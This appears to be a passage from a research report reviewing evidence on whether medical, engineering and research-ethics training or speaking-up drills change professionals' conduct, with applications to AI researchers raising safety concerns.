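Researchers would usually call an effect of 0.35 small to moderate. It amounts to a fall of about 0.2 points, which looks tiny on a scale from 1 to 7 because most students give similar answers. The average in that study was about 5.6, and a student only 0.6 below it would score lower than roughly five-sixths of her classmates. The 11 studies didn't all use the Jefferson Scale, so 0.35 is only an illustration, but it shows that a fall of 0.2 isn't obviously trivial.

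Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference in a newer study, *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education*, which surveyed students in all five years at Leicester's medical school. Students in the clinical phase scored 1.82 points lower than those who hadn't reached it. With the same standard deviation, that is an effect size of 0.16. If we picked one student at random from each phase, the clinical student would have the lower score about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.4 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

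Several studies that followed the same students over time have found no decline. Among the 336 students, the average score rose by 2.85 points between the second year and the fifth, an effect of 0.25. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* followed 493 American students in six classes, whose empathy was either unchanged or higher at the end. *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise over six years at the University of Navarra in Spain, but that school had added workshops to its clinical rotations, so its students weren't getting ordinary training. The third-year students in *Humanism at heart* showed no significant decline, but they had taken a course in humanism, so their training wasn't ordinary either.

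Other results are contrary or mixed. HealthDay (2020) reports that a much larger study led by Hojat, of 10,751 students at 41 American osteopathic medical schools, found less empathy among students in the later years. But only 1,958 fourth-year students took part, compared with 3,616 first-years, so differences in who replied could have affected this study too. The review *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students’ empathy* includes a Portuguese study of 77 students that found no overall decline in empathy but a significant decline among women as they began clinical work.

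Medical training therefore probably does not erode empathy everywhere. Some schools may reduce it while others increase it, depending on local conditions. Alternatively, the small shifts in both directions may mostly reflect who fills in the questionnaire.

Individual scores can also change a lot even when the average is stable. From a test statistic reported in the study of 336 students, we estimate that the standard deviation of the changes was about 11 points, nearly four times the average rise. If the changes followed a bell curve, about four students in ten scored lower in their fifth year than in their second. The correlation between students' second-year and fifth-year scores was only about 0.5. Some of this movement is surely noise, since people answer questionnaires differently on different days. Still, if a school admitted students based on such a score, their ranking would be rather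 different three years later.

### From scores to conduct

An empathy score is a self-report, the lowest of the four rungs of evidence. All 18 studies in the Neumann review relied on trainees' ratings of themselves. Colliver and colleagues argue that the patient is a better judge of a doctor's empathy than the doctor, and they knew of no study that had checked these questionnaires against patients' opinions. They also suggest that trainees who feel unprepared for new responsibilities may mistake that feeling for a loss of empathy.

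The checks that Neumann and colleagues found a year later gave conflicting results. In two studies, students or doctors who rated themselves as more empathic also got higher ratings from senior staff or patients. In a third, by Chen and colleagues, students' self-ratings fell between the second and third years while examiners saw more empathic behavior in simulated consultations. Students know that examiners are looking for empathy, so they may have been acting. They may also have become better at showing concern while feeling less of it, or begun to judge themselves more harshly after meeting real patients. Someone who had only the questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that the students were behaving less empathically.

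If empathy scores have a modest correlation of 0.3 with conduct, as assumed in the arithmetic on selection, a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in the score would predict a fall of about 0.05 standard deviations in conduct, which no colleague would notice. Even a fall of 0.35 in the score would predict a fall of only about 0.1 in conduct. These estimates also assume that when one person's score drops, her conduct changes as much as the differences between people would suggest, which nobody has shown.

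Empathy is also a poor measure of candor. A doctor who feels a patient's distress keenly may be tempted to hide a mistake to spare the patient more distress. A drop in empathy scores shows that some students feel differently about patients, or describe their feelings differently, but it is little evidence of whether they would report an error. The survey by Feudtner and colleagues is older and cruder than most of the empathy studies, but it is more useful here because it recorded what students said they had done.

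### Engineers and AI researchers

Engineering has a rough equivalent of the empathy studies. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech used surveys that followed students at several American colleges through their engineering degrees. The students came to attach less importance to professional and ethical responsibilities and to understanding the consequences of technology. How much they cared was also related to how much their programme emphasized these things. Cech blames a culture in which engineers treat social questions as separate from "real" technical work. A student who absorbs this view could come to see a safety concern as somebody else's job without deciding that safety is unimportant.

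Cech's study has the same main weakness as the empathy research, because it relies on students' own ratings of what mattered to them. But her subject is closer to this report's, since caution in AI research depends more on thinking about consequences than on warmth toward a patient.

Machine-learning papers show some of what newcomers to AI learn to value. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), analysed highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The papers mostly justified the research by its performance, novelty, efficiency and similar qualities. Few explained how the work met a need in society, and almost none discussed how it might do harm. A doctoral student who learns to write by imitating successful papers would pick up these priorities without anyone stating them, much as the invented medical student learned from the grading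 form.

The evidence about papers supports only limited conclusions. Researchers may worry about harm but leave it out of their papers because reviewers don't ask for it. All of these papers also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, after which AI safety became much more prominent. The study describes the literature that trainees read, not how the trainees changed.

No study appears to have followed AI researchers through their training. The large survey of people who write AI papers, described earlier, asked for their views only once. Nobody knows whether students who start a doctorate worried about safety are still worried five years later, or still act on that worry.

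The medical research gives some reason to expect certain kinds of erosion in AI researchers and not others. Much of the distress that Neumann and colleagues describe comes from contact with suffering and death, which AI researchers don't face at work. Fear of a bad evaluation and the wish to fit in are more likely to affect them, because a junior AI researcher depends on senior colleagues for references, co-authorship and often computing time. If she responds as the Pennsylvania students did, she may keep her concern about safety but gradually say less about it, a change that a survey of attitudes would not detect.

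Hafferty's list of places to look would also work in an AI company. An observer could find out whether researchers who delay a launch get promoted, how much computing time the company gives to safety tests, and what people call the release review when its organisers aren't in the room. This would be cheaper than following hundreds of people for years and would make the idea of a hidden curriculum specific enough to test.

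Anyone who follows AI researchers over time will have to keep track of those who leave. Medical students mostly stay until they graduate, but missing replies still put the decline in doubt. AI researchers change employers easily. If the most worried people quit, a yearly survey of the remaining staff would show concern about safety falling even if nobody had changed their mind.

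## Whether teaching changes character or conduct

If a joke or a grading form can unintentionally change how trainees behave, a course designed to change their behavior might too. Teachers in medicine, science and business have evaluated hundreds of such courses, and most report an improvement. But they have mostly measured students' self-reports or test answers. They have seldom checked whether the gains last, and very few have looked at what the students did afterward.

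### Professionalism and ethics courses in medicine

Sadeq, Guraya and colleagues (2025), in *Medical professionalism education*, brought together eight earlier reviews of courses meant to make medical students more honest, responsible or compassionate. The reviews covered 367 studies and almost 118,000 students. Some students kept portfolios of reflections on their cases or gave one another feedback. Others watched and argued about short films of awkward clinical situations. In some anatomy courses, students watched recorded interviews with the people whose bodies they were dissecting, or met the donors' families.

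Most of the reviews reported improvements, either in professionalism as a whole or in empathy and compassion. None pooled the results into an average effect, so we can't tell how large the improvements were. Using a standard quality checklist, Sadeq and colleagues rated four of the reviews as low and four as critically low, partly because those reviews hadn't properly assessed bias in the studies they covered.

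Sadeq and colleagues think the lack of bias checks in eight reviews has only a minor impact on their conclusions, but this seems to understate the problem. Students may improve because of a course, because they have another term's experience, or because they have learned which answers their teachers like. A review that doesn't check for bias can't show which explanation is right, and combining eight reviews with the same weakness doesn't help much.

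There is also little evidence on how long the improvements last. In the two reviews that reported the length of the teaching, it ranged from half a minute to two and a half hours. Little of it is likely to have affected how someone practised medicine years later.

Research on ethics courses has similar gaps. Moreira, Teixeira and Leão, in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, concluded that medical ethics teaching seems to have a positive impact, but they found weaknesses in how evaluators had measured it. They recommend that future studies use control groups, test students again later and focus more on behavior. In *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals* (2024), most of the 16 studies that tested training reported gains, but these were in knowledge, attitudes, values or competencies.

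Research on healthcare ethics education pays much less attention to conduct at work than to abilities such as recognising an ethical problem or reasoning about it. In *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years*, Yin, Wei and Zheng (2026) sorted 145 publications by topic, placing 40 under abilities and three under moral behavior. These counts don't measure whether any course worked. In an earlier review of 134 papers, *Developing medical professionalism in future doctors*, Passi, Doug and colleagues (2010) found that most of the work on teaching described a single method, with very little comparison between methods.

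One exception is *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics*, a 2017 study by Khaje Mozaffari and colleagues. Students took a 12-hour ethics workshop and then had three months of morning reports with ethics professors. A morning report is a hospital meeting where students present patients to senior doctors. Afterwards, observers found that the students respected patients' privacy, and presented them without identifying details, in more than three-quarters of cases.

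This evidence is about real conduct, so it belongs on the highest of the four rungs. But the ethics professors also changed the workplace. Students may have become more careful because someone who cared about privacy was now at the meeting, and a workplace view would predict the same result. A follow-up in a department without ethics professors would help distinguish learning from supervision.

### Research-ethics courses

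Courses in the *responsible conduct of research* are closer to what AI researchers might take. They cover topics such as handling data, sharing credit and dealing with misconduct. American funding bodies began requiring them for some researchers in the early 1990s, so many evaluations are available.

Logan Watts and colleagues pooled evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences (*Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?*, 2017) and found that the average effect depended heavily on what the evaluators measured.

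| What the test measured | Average effect, in standard deviations | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 78% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 65% |
| Moral judgment | 0.25 | 60% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. An effect of zero would give 50%.

Knowledge is relatively easy to improve because students can memorise the answers to typical questions, such as which of several tasks does not count as a contribution to a scientific paper. In a common test of moral judgment, people read a dilemma and rank the reasons for acting one way or another. They score higher if they consistently put principles ahead of self-interest or rule-following, an ability that usually takes years to develop.

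Even the gains in judgment and reasoning were measured with tests, and a respectable gain on a test may not be visible at work. If test scores correlate with conduct at 0.3, the modest figure we assumed earlier, effects of 0.25 to 0.39 would predict an improvement in conduct of only about 0.1 standard deviations. By comparison, the employer who hired only the top tenth of applicants gained about half a standard deviation.

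Some courses do much better than others. The more successful ones have tended to be separate seminars in which students work through realistic cases and practise making decisions. Across 30 evaluations of research-conduct courses, the best predictor of success was whether students had to think about how they would personally handle a problem in their own field, including the pressures and emotions involved. Debating cases as an intellectual exercise, which many teachers consider the best method, was significantly less effective.

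An AI researcher might discuss whether companies should delay releases, or she might decide what she would write to her own manager if 3 of 200 runs looked odd four days before a launch. In the second exercise, she has to consider that the bug may be her fault and that her manager has already announced the date.

Ethics courses that had students apply ethical guidelines improved knowledge more, but courses without guidelines tended to do better when all outcomes were combined. This may be because students resist conclusions they haven't reached themselves, or stop thinking about a case once they have the official answer. But these comparisons are between existing courses, so the ones with guidelines may have differed in other ways. Evaluators in this field also often count plans to act, or confidence in one's ability to act, as "behavior".

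Some courses may do harm. Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*, tested 173 people from courses at American research universities and medical schools. The courses did not make their decisions more ethical, and decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, got worse. Participants became more aware of the situation and their own motives, but less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives. They also became more willing to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

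The decline in seeking help is worrying because escalation depends on it. Antes and colleagues suggest that courses may make people overconfident about handling ethical problems, or lead them to overemphasize how ethical they already are. A researcher who has just passed an ethics course might see less reason to ask a colleague whether she is being fair. Only a fifth of the instructors contacted enrolled their courses, but people rarely volunteer a course they think is bad, so these were probably not unusually poor ones. The study shows that a course can backfire, but not that most do. Its participants were answering written problems, and the pooled evidence is more favorable.

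*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019) tested a technique meant to discourage practices that make findings look stronger than they are, but the experiment didn't support the main hypothesis. If anything, the technique seemed to prompt researchers to rationalise. The paper suggests that changing research environments may work better than trying to reform individuals, although the experiment did not compare the two.

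Results from business are no more encouraging. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) covered 25 programmes and found minimal effects on ethical perceptions, behavior or awareness. A later meta-analysis, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, found that focused professional workshops were especially effective, but also found considerable problems with many of the outcomes evaluators used.

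In *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026) examined 162 articles on research-conduct courses. About two-thirds used a questionnaire or test that nobody had described as validated, meaning checked to see that it measures what it should. The team found 15 measures that dealt with research practice and had at least some evidence of validation. Only five include any questions about dealing with misconduct. One has a question about how likely people would be to confront a colleague, but none has a question about protecting people who report problems.

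An evaluator could therefore choose one of the better measures available and still learn almost nothing about whether a course made people more willing to escalate. This makes the small average effects hard to interpret, because teaching may have little influence on such conduct or evaluators may not have looked for an effect.

### Codes and courses in computing

The simplest form of ethics teaching is to ask people to read a code of ethics. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, members should avoid harm and be honest about their systems' limitations. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave software engineering students and professional developers a series of written workplace dilemmas. Some participants saw the code first,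 but this made no detectable difference to their decisions.

Reading a page of principles is very weak teaching, so this result is only weak evidence against a term-long seminar, though it does count against companies that expect circulating a code to change behavior. The dilemmas were also an easy test in some ways, because participants had just read the code and could choose the ethical answer without annoying anyone. If the code didn't affect their answers then, it is unlikely to affect what they do months later under a deadline.

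Some universities now put ethics lessons inside ordinary computer science courses. A student learning to build a recommendation system, for example, might also consider how it could affect its users. This could counter the culture that Cech described among engineers, in which social questions seem separate from technical work. In *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022), Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto evaluated such lessons by surveying students about their attitudes. They found encouraging changes in students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it.

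Interest and confidence are worth having, but survey measures of them are the lowest level of evidence that teaching has changed character or conduct. Confidence is particularly ambiguous, because a student may gain it by getting better at spotting problems or by no longer realising how many she misses. The overconfidence that Antes and colleagues feared would look like a success on this kind of survey.

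Courses on AI safety usually have more technical content. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reviews a selection of courses in several countries. The university courses typically teach how models work, then the main safety concepts, then how to test a model and analyse its failures. The courses at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon include practical technical work, while the Japanese courses tend to focus more on ethics and general literacy. Students write essays, give presentations or complete projects.

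Tan and colleagues also designed their own seven-week course for 35 students at a Japanese university. The course involved no programming. Groups of students picked a risk, worked out whom it might harm, planned how to test for it and proposed ways to reduce it. Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, a midterm presentation for 30%, and a final presentation and report for 50%. The teachers graded the project on its risk analysis, testing plan, evidence and communication.

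These assignments are reasonable tests of whether students can notice and weigh a danger. But a student could get full marks without revealing an error of their own or persisting with a concern after someone with authority has dismissed it.

The evaluation was an anonymous survey at the end of the course. Of the 19 students who replied, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of learning to reason about ethics and safety. If none of the students who didn't reply had achieved it, the share would fall from 84% to 46%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the design is feasible and effective. The survey supports feasibility, but showing effectiveness would require comparing the students' work with that of similar people who hadn't taken the course. One student project led to a paper at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, which is a better sign of skill than a survey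 rating.

### A class that changed what students bought

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested an ethics class without relying on what students said. They randomly assigned students in large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Both groups read a philosophical article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic in a small class. The researchers then obtained records of what many of the students had bought at campus restaurants before and after the class.

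Students who had studied the ethics of meat became less likely to buy it, while meat purchases in the charity group didn't change. The meat group was also more likely to say that eating meat from factory farms is wrong.

This is much stronger evidence than a survey. Because both groups had the same kind of class, neither a teacher's attention nor the students' characters when they enrolled can explain the difference. The study also used purchase records, so students couldn't exaggerate what they did, as the German doctors did about disinfecting their hands. But the records covered only some of the students and only what they bought on campus. The change was also modest, and most of the students who had been buying meat continued to do so. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the class had made the difference.

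*Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* reports that a second study by the same team also found a decrease, which makes a fluke less likely. The article argues that this kind of teaching might therefore also make people more open-minded or more attached to the truth. That is possible, but it is a large inference, because a student can act on an argument about meat at her next meal while giving up very little, whereas a scientist who becomes more attached to the truth may have to withdraw a paper.

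Schwitzgebel's earlier work gave much less reason for optimism. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), which he wrote with Joshua Rust, compared ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other fields on behavior such as voting, giving to charity, staying in touch with their mothers and replying to students' emails. For some of these, Schwitzgebel and Rust could check the professors' accounts against other evidence. Overall, the ethicists behaved much like the other professors. They were more likely to say that eating meat was wrong, but there was no clear sign that they ate less of it.

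The studies of students and professors answered different questions. The first found that one class can affect what students eat. The second found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, but nobody randomly assigned them to their subjects, so we don't know how the ethicists would have behaved if they had become chemists. People may choose ethics because they enjoy arguments, or because they find it hard to be good. Ethicists may also be better than most people at finding reasons to excuse themselves.

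The students, by contrast, had just considered a single choice that they were about to face again. An ethicist who spends the year studying theories of punishment has no comparable decision coming up. A safety researcher could be in the ethicist's position. She may know a great deal about how AI systems could deceive people and still leave an awkward detail out of her own report.

### Whether a course could change someone's character

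A student who buys less meat may have accepted one argument about one kind of food without becoming more compassionate. To show that her disposition has changed, researchers would need evidence that she also acts differently in other situations. Personality studies give some idea of how likely such a broad change is.

In *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (2017), Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled studies that tracked personality during treatment, usually psychotherapy. They found marked changes within months, and follow-ups suggested that these lasted after the treatment ended. Experiments with control groups showed changes too, so the patients weren't only recovering on their own. These results are evidence against the view that adults' characters are fixed.

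The largest changes were in emotional stability (how calm and resilient a person is), and patients with anxiety disorders changed the most, which makes sense because therapists try to reduce anxiety. Conscientiousness, which seems more relevant to caution, changed less. The results therefore don't imply that therapy, let alone a course, could make people more careful or honest to the same extent.

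Therapy also has some advantages over an ethics course. Patients usually come because they are suffering and want to change, whereas many students take an ethics course because their university requires it, and most probably think they are already honest. A therapist may work with one patient for months and adapt to what she says, while a course has one timetable for everyone. Distressed patients also have more room to improve on a measure of emotional stability than a typical researcher.

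Some of the change seen in therapy may be recovery from illness rather than a change of character. A depressed person who recovers will describe herself as more sociable and less worried, perhaps because she has returned to how she was before she became ill. An AI researcher who has always kept her doubts to herself has no earlier habit of candor to return to.

Emotional stability could still matter for escalation. A researcher who is terrified of conflict may know exactly what is wrong with a release but be unable to tell a director. If she became less anxious, she might speak up more without caring more about safety. Nobody has shown this in AI researchers, and a company shouldn't send its staff to therapy to make its products safer. But the possibility suggests that teachers who want more people to speak up might do better to reduce their fear of conflict than to try to change their values.

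### What helps a lesson reach conduct

A model by the psychologist James Rest, which Yin and colleagues use, can help explain why the class on meat affected what students did when so many courses affect only their answers. It divides moral behavior into four processes: noticing an ethical issue, judging what is right, caring enough about doing it to put it ahead of other aims, and acting on that judgment. Ethics courses and their tests tend to concentrate on the first two. In the meat study, the last was easy because a persuaded student only had to order something else.

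The choice also came up often, so she had many chances to act while the argument was fresh. She didn't need anyone's permission to order the beans, and doing so couldn't get her a bad reference. The students presenting patients at morning report were in a somewhat similar position, since they had a specific task to do differently and did it repeatedly. This pattern comes from two very different studies, one of which lacked a clear comparison, so it is more of a hypothesis than a finding. It does fit the evidence that research-ethics courses work better when students think about what they would do themselves.

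Some parts of safety-conscious judgment, like ordering lunch, involve small choices that a person makes alone and often. An AI researcher who runs safety tests could practice candor several times a week by listing her own recent software changes in every report, and a colleague could check the reports against the record of changes to the code. She could similarly practice caution by opening the full records of any odd result instead of accepting the pass. A single good class on either habit might plausibly have an effect.

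Escalation is different because a researcher may need to do it only once in several years, by which time she will have forgotten most of the class. She also has to do it in front of other people, and the person she contradicts may decide whether she gets promoted. Even if a course has convinced her that she should go over her manager's head, she still has to work out what to say, which is why some hospitals have staff rehearse the words.

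## Whether speaking up can be learned by practice

Hospitals that train staff to speak up often treat it as a practical skill, like inserting a breathing tube. Trainees learn a set way to word a challenge, try it on an actor playing a senior doctor, and then discuss what happened. If this works, similar training could teach a timid AI researcher to take a concern over her manager's head without first having to become bolder.

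### Wording a challenge

The *two-challenge rule* came to medicine from flying. Guttman, in *The Two Challenge Rule*, traces it to an army aviation manual. Under the rule, a crew member who sees a colleague do something unsafe challenges them, and does so again if there is no response. If the second challenge also gets no response, the crew member may take over the colleague's critical duties.

A nurse can't usually take over an operation, so the hospital version ends with a call to someone more senior. The *Two-Challenge Rule*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies when someone is still worried about a patient after asking for clarification. She must then voice her concern at least twice, and the person she challenges must acknowledge it. If the outcome is still unacceptable, she goes to a supervisor, and further up if necessary, and tells the whole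 team that she has asked for more input. AHRQ recommends saving the rule for situations with a high risk of harm.

The duty to ask twice helps because a surgeon who is concentrating may not have heard the first time. A nurse who knows beforehand that she must repeat herself doesn't need to work out, under pressure, whether the surgeon's silence meant no.

In *graded assertiveness*, a speaker raises a concern mildly and then more firmly, most often in three steps known as CUS: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue". A nurse might say that she is concerned about the patient's oxygen level, then that she is uncomfortable with another attempt at the breathing tube, and finally that this is a safety issue and the team has to stop. *An approach to speaking up*, from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, advises each work area to agree on a standard way to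 raise concerns. A surgeon who doesn't know the code may think a nurse who says "uncomfortable" is describing her mood rather than giving a warning.

After a simulation, trainees and an instructor hold a *debrief*, which lasts 15 to 20 minutes according to an article in The Hospitalist. The instructor first lets people say how they feel, because unaddressed emotions can get in the way later. They then agree on a few points to discuss, since there isn't time for everything. Finally, the instructor uses *advocacy-inquiry*, which means saying what she saw and what she made of it, then asking what the trainee was thinking. For example, she might tell a trainee that she was worried when he looked at the monitor three times without speaking, and ask what was going through his mind. His answer matters because a trainee who didn't understand the reading needs different practice from one who understood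 it but was afraid to say so.

### Trials with doctors, nurses and students

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to anesthesia residents, doctors still in training, and gave them simulated cases in which someone needed challenging. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) report in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* that the residents' speaking up improved. But Pian-Smith's team had told the residents they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores as a result.

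Some of the same researchers then ran a stricter test. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 fully qualified anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions to take a 50-minute workshop either before a simulated operation (35 people) or after it (36). According to the trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the workshop included conversational techniques, a formula for wording a challenge, and role-play. Before the simulation, the control group had a lesson on CPR instead. In the simulation, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone when she shouldn't have, and a fellow anesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for air in the patient's bloodstream.

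The workshop made no significant difference to how the anesthesiologists responded to any of the three events. Only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anesthesiologist. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If the workshop had raised that share from 25% to 45%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the improvement more than half the time. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an hour of rehearsal will greatly change how experienced professionals behave.

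Longer or repeated practice might do better. *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* studied 52 respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta, Canada. All of them learned about CUS in their course, and about half were randomly assigned to also practice on a computer simulation in which they had to use CUS to change a doctor's mind. Some weeks later, each student walked in on an actor playing a senior anesthesiologist, who was failing for the third time to insert a breathing tube as the patient got worse. He ignored the first challenge and answered the second by saying that he was responsible for what happened. To succeed, a student had to challenge him explicitly three times within three minutes.

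Of the students who had done the computer simulation, 78% succeeded, compared with 70% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Several months later, 34 of the students returned and faced a different scenario, in which a doctor broke the rules of sterile procedure. The success rate was 56% in both groups, and only 3 students used any of the CUS words. The students may have forgotten the words, or thought them too dramatic for a calmer situation.

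The difference between the two colleges was much larger. In the first scenario, 95% of students at one college succeeded, compared with 60% at the other. The researchers later learned that an instructor at the more successful college had been urging students to challenge authority, and practising it with them, since they started the programme. No one at the other college had a similar role. This evidence is promising, but the colleges may well have differed in other ways, so the instructor may not explain the gap. An effect of the instructor would fit Aristotle's view that people who learn by practice need a teacher. It would also fit the workplace view, because spending two years with someone who welcomes challenges is like training in a different workplace.

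Other experiments have had better results. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a randomised trial by Thomas and colleagues in which people who had learned teamwork skills asked more questions and were more assertive during a simulated resuscitation than a control group. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial by Weiss and colleagues that compared two kinds of team training. Nurses and residents who learned assertiveness were more likely to speak up than those who took a general teamwork course. Both groups took a course, so extra attention from instructors is unlikely to explain the difference.

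Assertiveness training also improved speaking-up behavior among nurses and nursing students, by an average of 0.58 standard deviations across nine studies with 804 participants. At that size, the average trained participant would outscore about 72% of untrained ones. The effect is larger than research-ethics courses had on tests of moral reasoning or judgment, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 1.03, so the true average could be slight or very large. *Simulation-Based Training for Nursing Students to Improve Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, also links simulation to better communication and teamwork, and to students recognising and reporting more incidents.

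Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires and exercises. Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found most of them inconclusive. They noted that the vast majority had measured perceptions, or speaking up in a simulation or classroom, rather than speaking up in clinical practice. In *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students*, Omura, Maguire and Levett-Jones (2017) judged the training effective for nurses and medical trainees, but none of the studies they reviewed had examined its direct effect on clinical outcomes.

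Attitudes can improve while conduct stays the same. In one study that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, training for interns used videos of senior doctors describing their own struggles to speak up as interns. The trained interns felt more positive about speaking up to seniors but did no better in exercises with actors playing patients. In a Swiss trial summarised in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, operating-room staff who trained by simulation reported more willingness to speak up than staff who watched a video, but the trial relied on questionnaires.

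A few studies give some idea of what happens at work. *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care* describes nurses in Bihar, India, who learned the two-challenge rule while training to treat dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. One mentor recalled nurses telling doctors that the drug they had ordered would not prevent convulsions, and that the patient needed another for her blood pressure. It probably helped that the nurses had a specific medical objection and knew what to propose instead. This is a mentor's recollection, though, and doesn't show how often other nurses kept quiet.

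### What airlines found

Much of this training comes from *crew resource management* (CRM), which teaches flight crews to share information, divide up work and question one another's decisions. A first officer practises telling the captain that fuel is running low, and the captain practises asking for such information and using it. Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006) dates the idea to a 1979 conference at which NASA discussed its research on airline crashes. The research had found that more than 60 accidents to American jets between 1968 and 1976 involved failures in areas such as decision making and leadership. Airlines began introducing structured training in the early 1980s.

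CRM had a reputation for making flying safer by the time hospitals adopted it, but the evidence for this is weaker than that reputation suggests. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 accounts of CRM in aviation and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behavior in the intended ways. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) examined 28 more accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behavior were mixed, and the reviewers couldn't determine whether CRM had made anyone safer.

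O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues pooled 16 studies in *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008) and reached a more positive conclusion. They found a medium effect on knowledge and large effects on attitudes and behavior, and trainees rated the courses 4 out of 5 on average. This result conflicts less with the 2006 review than it seems to, because they could include only studies that reported enough data to calculate an effect. Both careful evaluators and those with good results may be more likely to report such data.

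We can't infer from a pilot's attitude or a good performance in a simulator how many crashes the training prevented. Accidents are so rare that even a large benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose an airline averages five accidents a decade. If it introduced a useless course, it would still have about one chance in eight of having two or fewer accidents in the next decade, and if that happened, its managers would probably credit the course. Aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance have also improved since 1980, so any fall in accidents since then could be due to those changes.

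CRM also trains the person in charge, which a speaking-up workshop for junior staff does not. A captain who has taken the course knows what the first officer is doing when he repeats himself, and knows that the airline expects an answer. An AI company that trained only its junior researchers would be copying half of the method. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, treat the training as one part of an organisation's strategy for managing error, and describe how the cultures of pilots, airlines and countries influence what happens in the cockpit.

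### Why a rehearsed phrase may fail at work

Learning a phrase for speaking up only helps someone who has noticed the problem. In the second Alberta scenario, the doctor dropped a line meant for the patient's artery into a bin, took it out again and carried on. Some students were looking straight at him and said nothing. To the researchers watching the videos, these students seemed not to have noticed, rather than to be struggling to speak up. The recorded debriefs supported this, because the students couldn't remember it happening. Once someone told them, almost all could explain why it was dangerous. They had been busy checking a ventilator and weren't expecting a doctor to do such a thing. An evaluator who saw only their silence might have sent them on an assertiveness course, when they needed practice at watching for problems.

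A problem in AI research can also become harder to notice because people have seen it too often. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the Challenger disaster described a "normalization of deviance", in which conditions at NASA and its contractors obscured safety concerns. If a safety test gives a few strange results before every launch and nothing bad follows, researchers may come to consider those results normal.

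People who notice a problem may doubt themselves. When Raemer and colleagues asked the Boston anesthesiologists what had held them back, the five most common answers were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes about others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for that person's experience, and expected repercussions. Respect for experience is often reasonable, since a senior colleague usually knows more. AHRQ's two-challenge rule is meant to counter the natural assumption that a leader who departs from established guidelines must know what he is doing. In AI research there may be no established guideline, and the person who designed the test may be the most admired scientist in the company.

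Knowing the other person was also among the five things that most often helped people speak up. Some anesthesiologists evidently found it easier to challenge someone they knew, while others didn't want to embarrass a friend. Two more of the five were getting a second opinion and having a formula for what to say. The formula may therefore be worth teaching, even though the workshop didn't change behavior overall.

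Simulations also leave out most of the risk of speaking up. The actor playing the surgeon won't hold a grudge afterward or write anyone's reference. *The ideal-reality gap*, a study based on interviews with nurse managers, warns that managers can mistake speaking up for a challenge to their authority. Speaking up also requires someone to speak to, and *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* notes that nurses often struggle to reach the person responsible for a patient who is getting worse. They need to know whom to call next as well as what to say.

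### A graded challenge in an AI laboratory

Someone who speaks up in an operating room has some advantages over an AI researcher. Everyone can see the patient's oxygen level on a screen and agrees that it mustn't keep falling, and the team will know within minutes who was right. A researcher's doubt about a test result may last for weeks, with no agreed right answer. New results may strengthen or weaken the doubt, so if she takes a firm position at the start, she may have to abandon that position later. She will also do much of the arguing in writing, where she can't tell whether a manager who hasn't replied is ignoring her or hasn't read the message.

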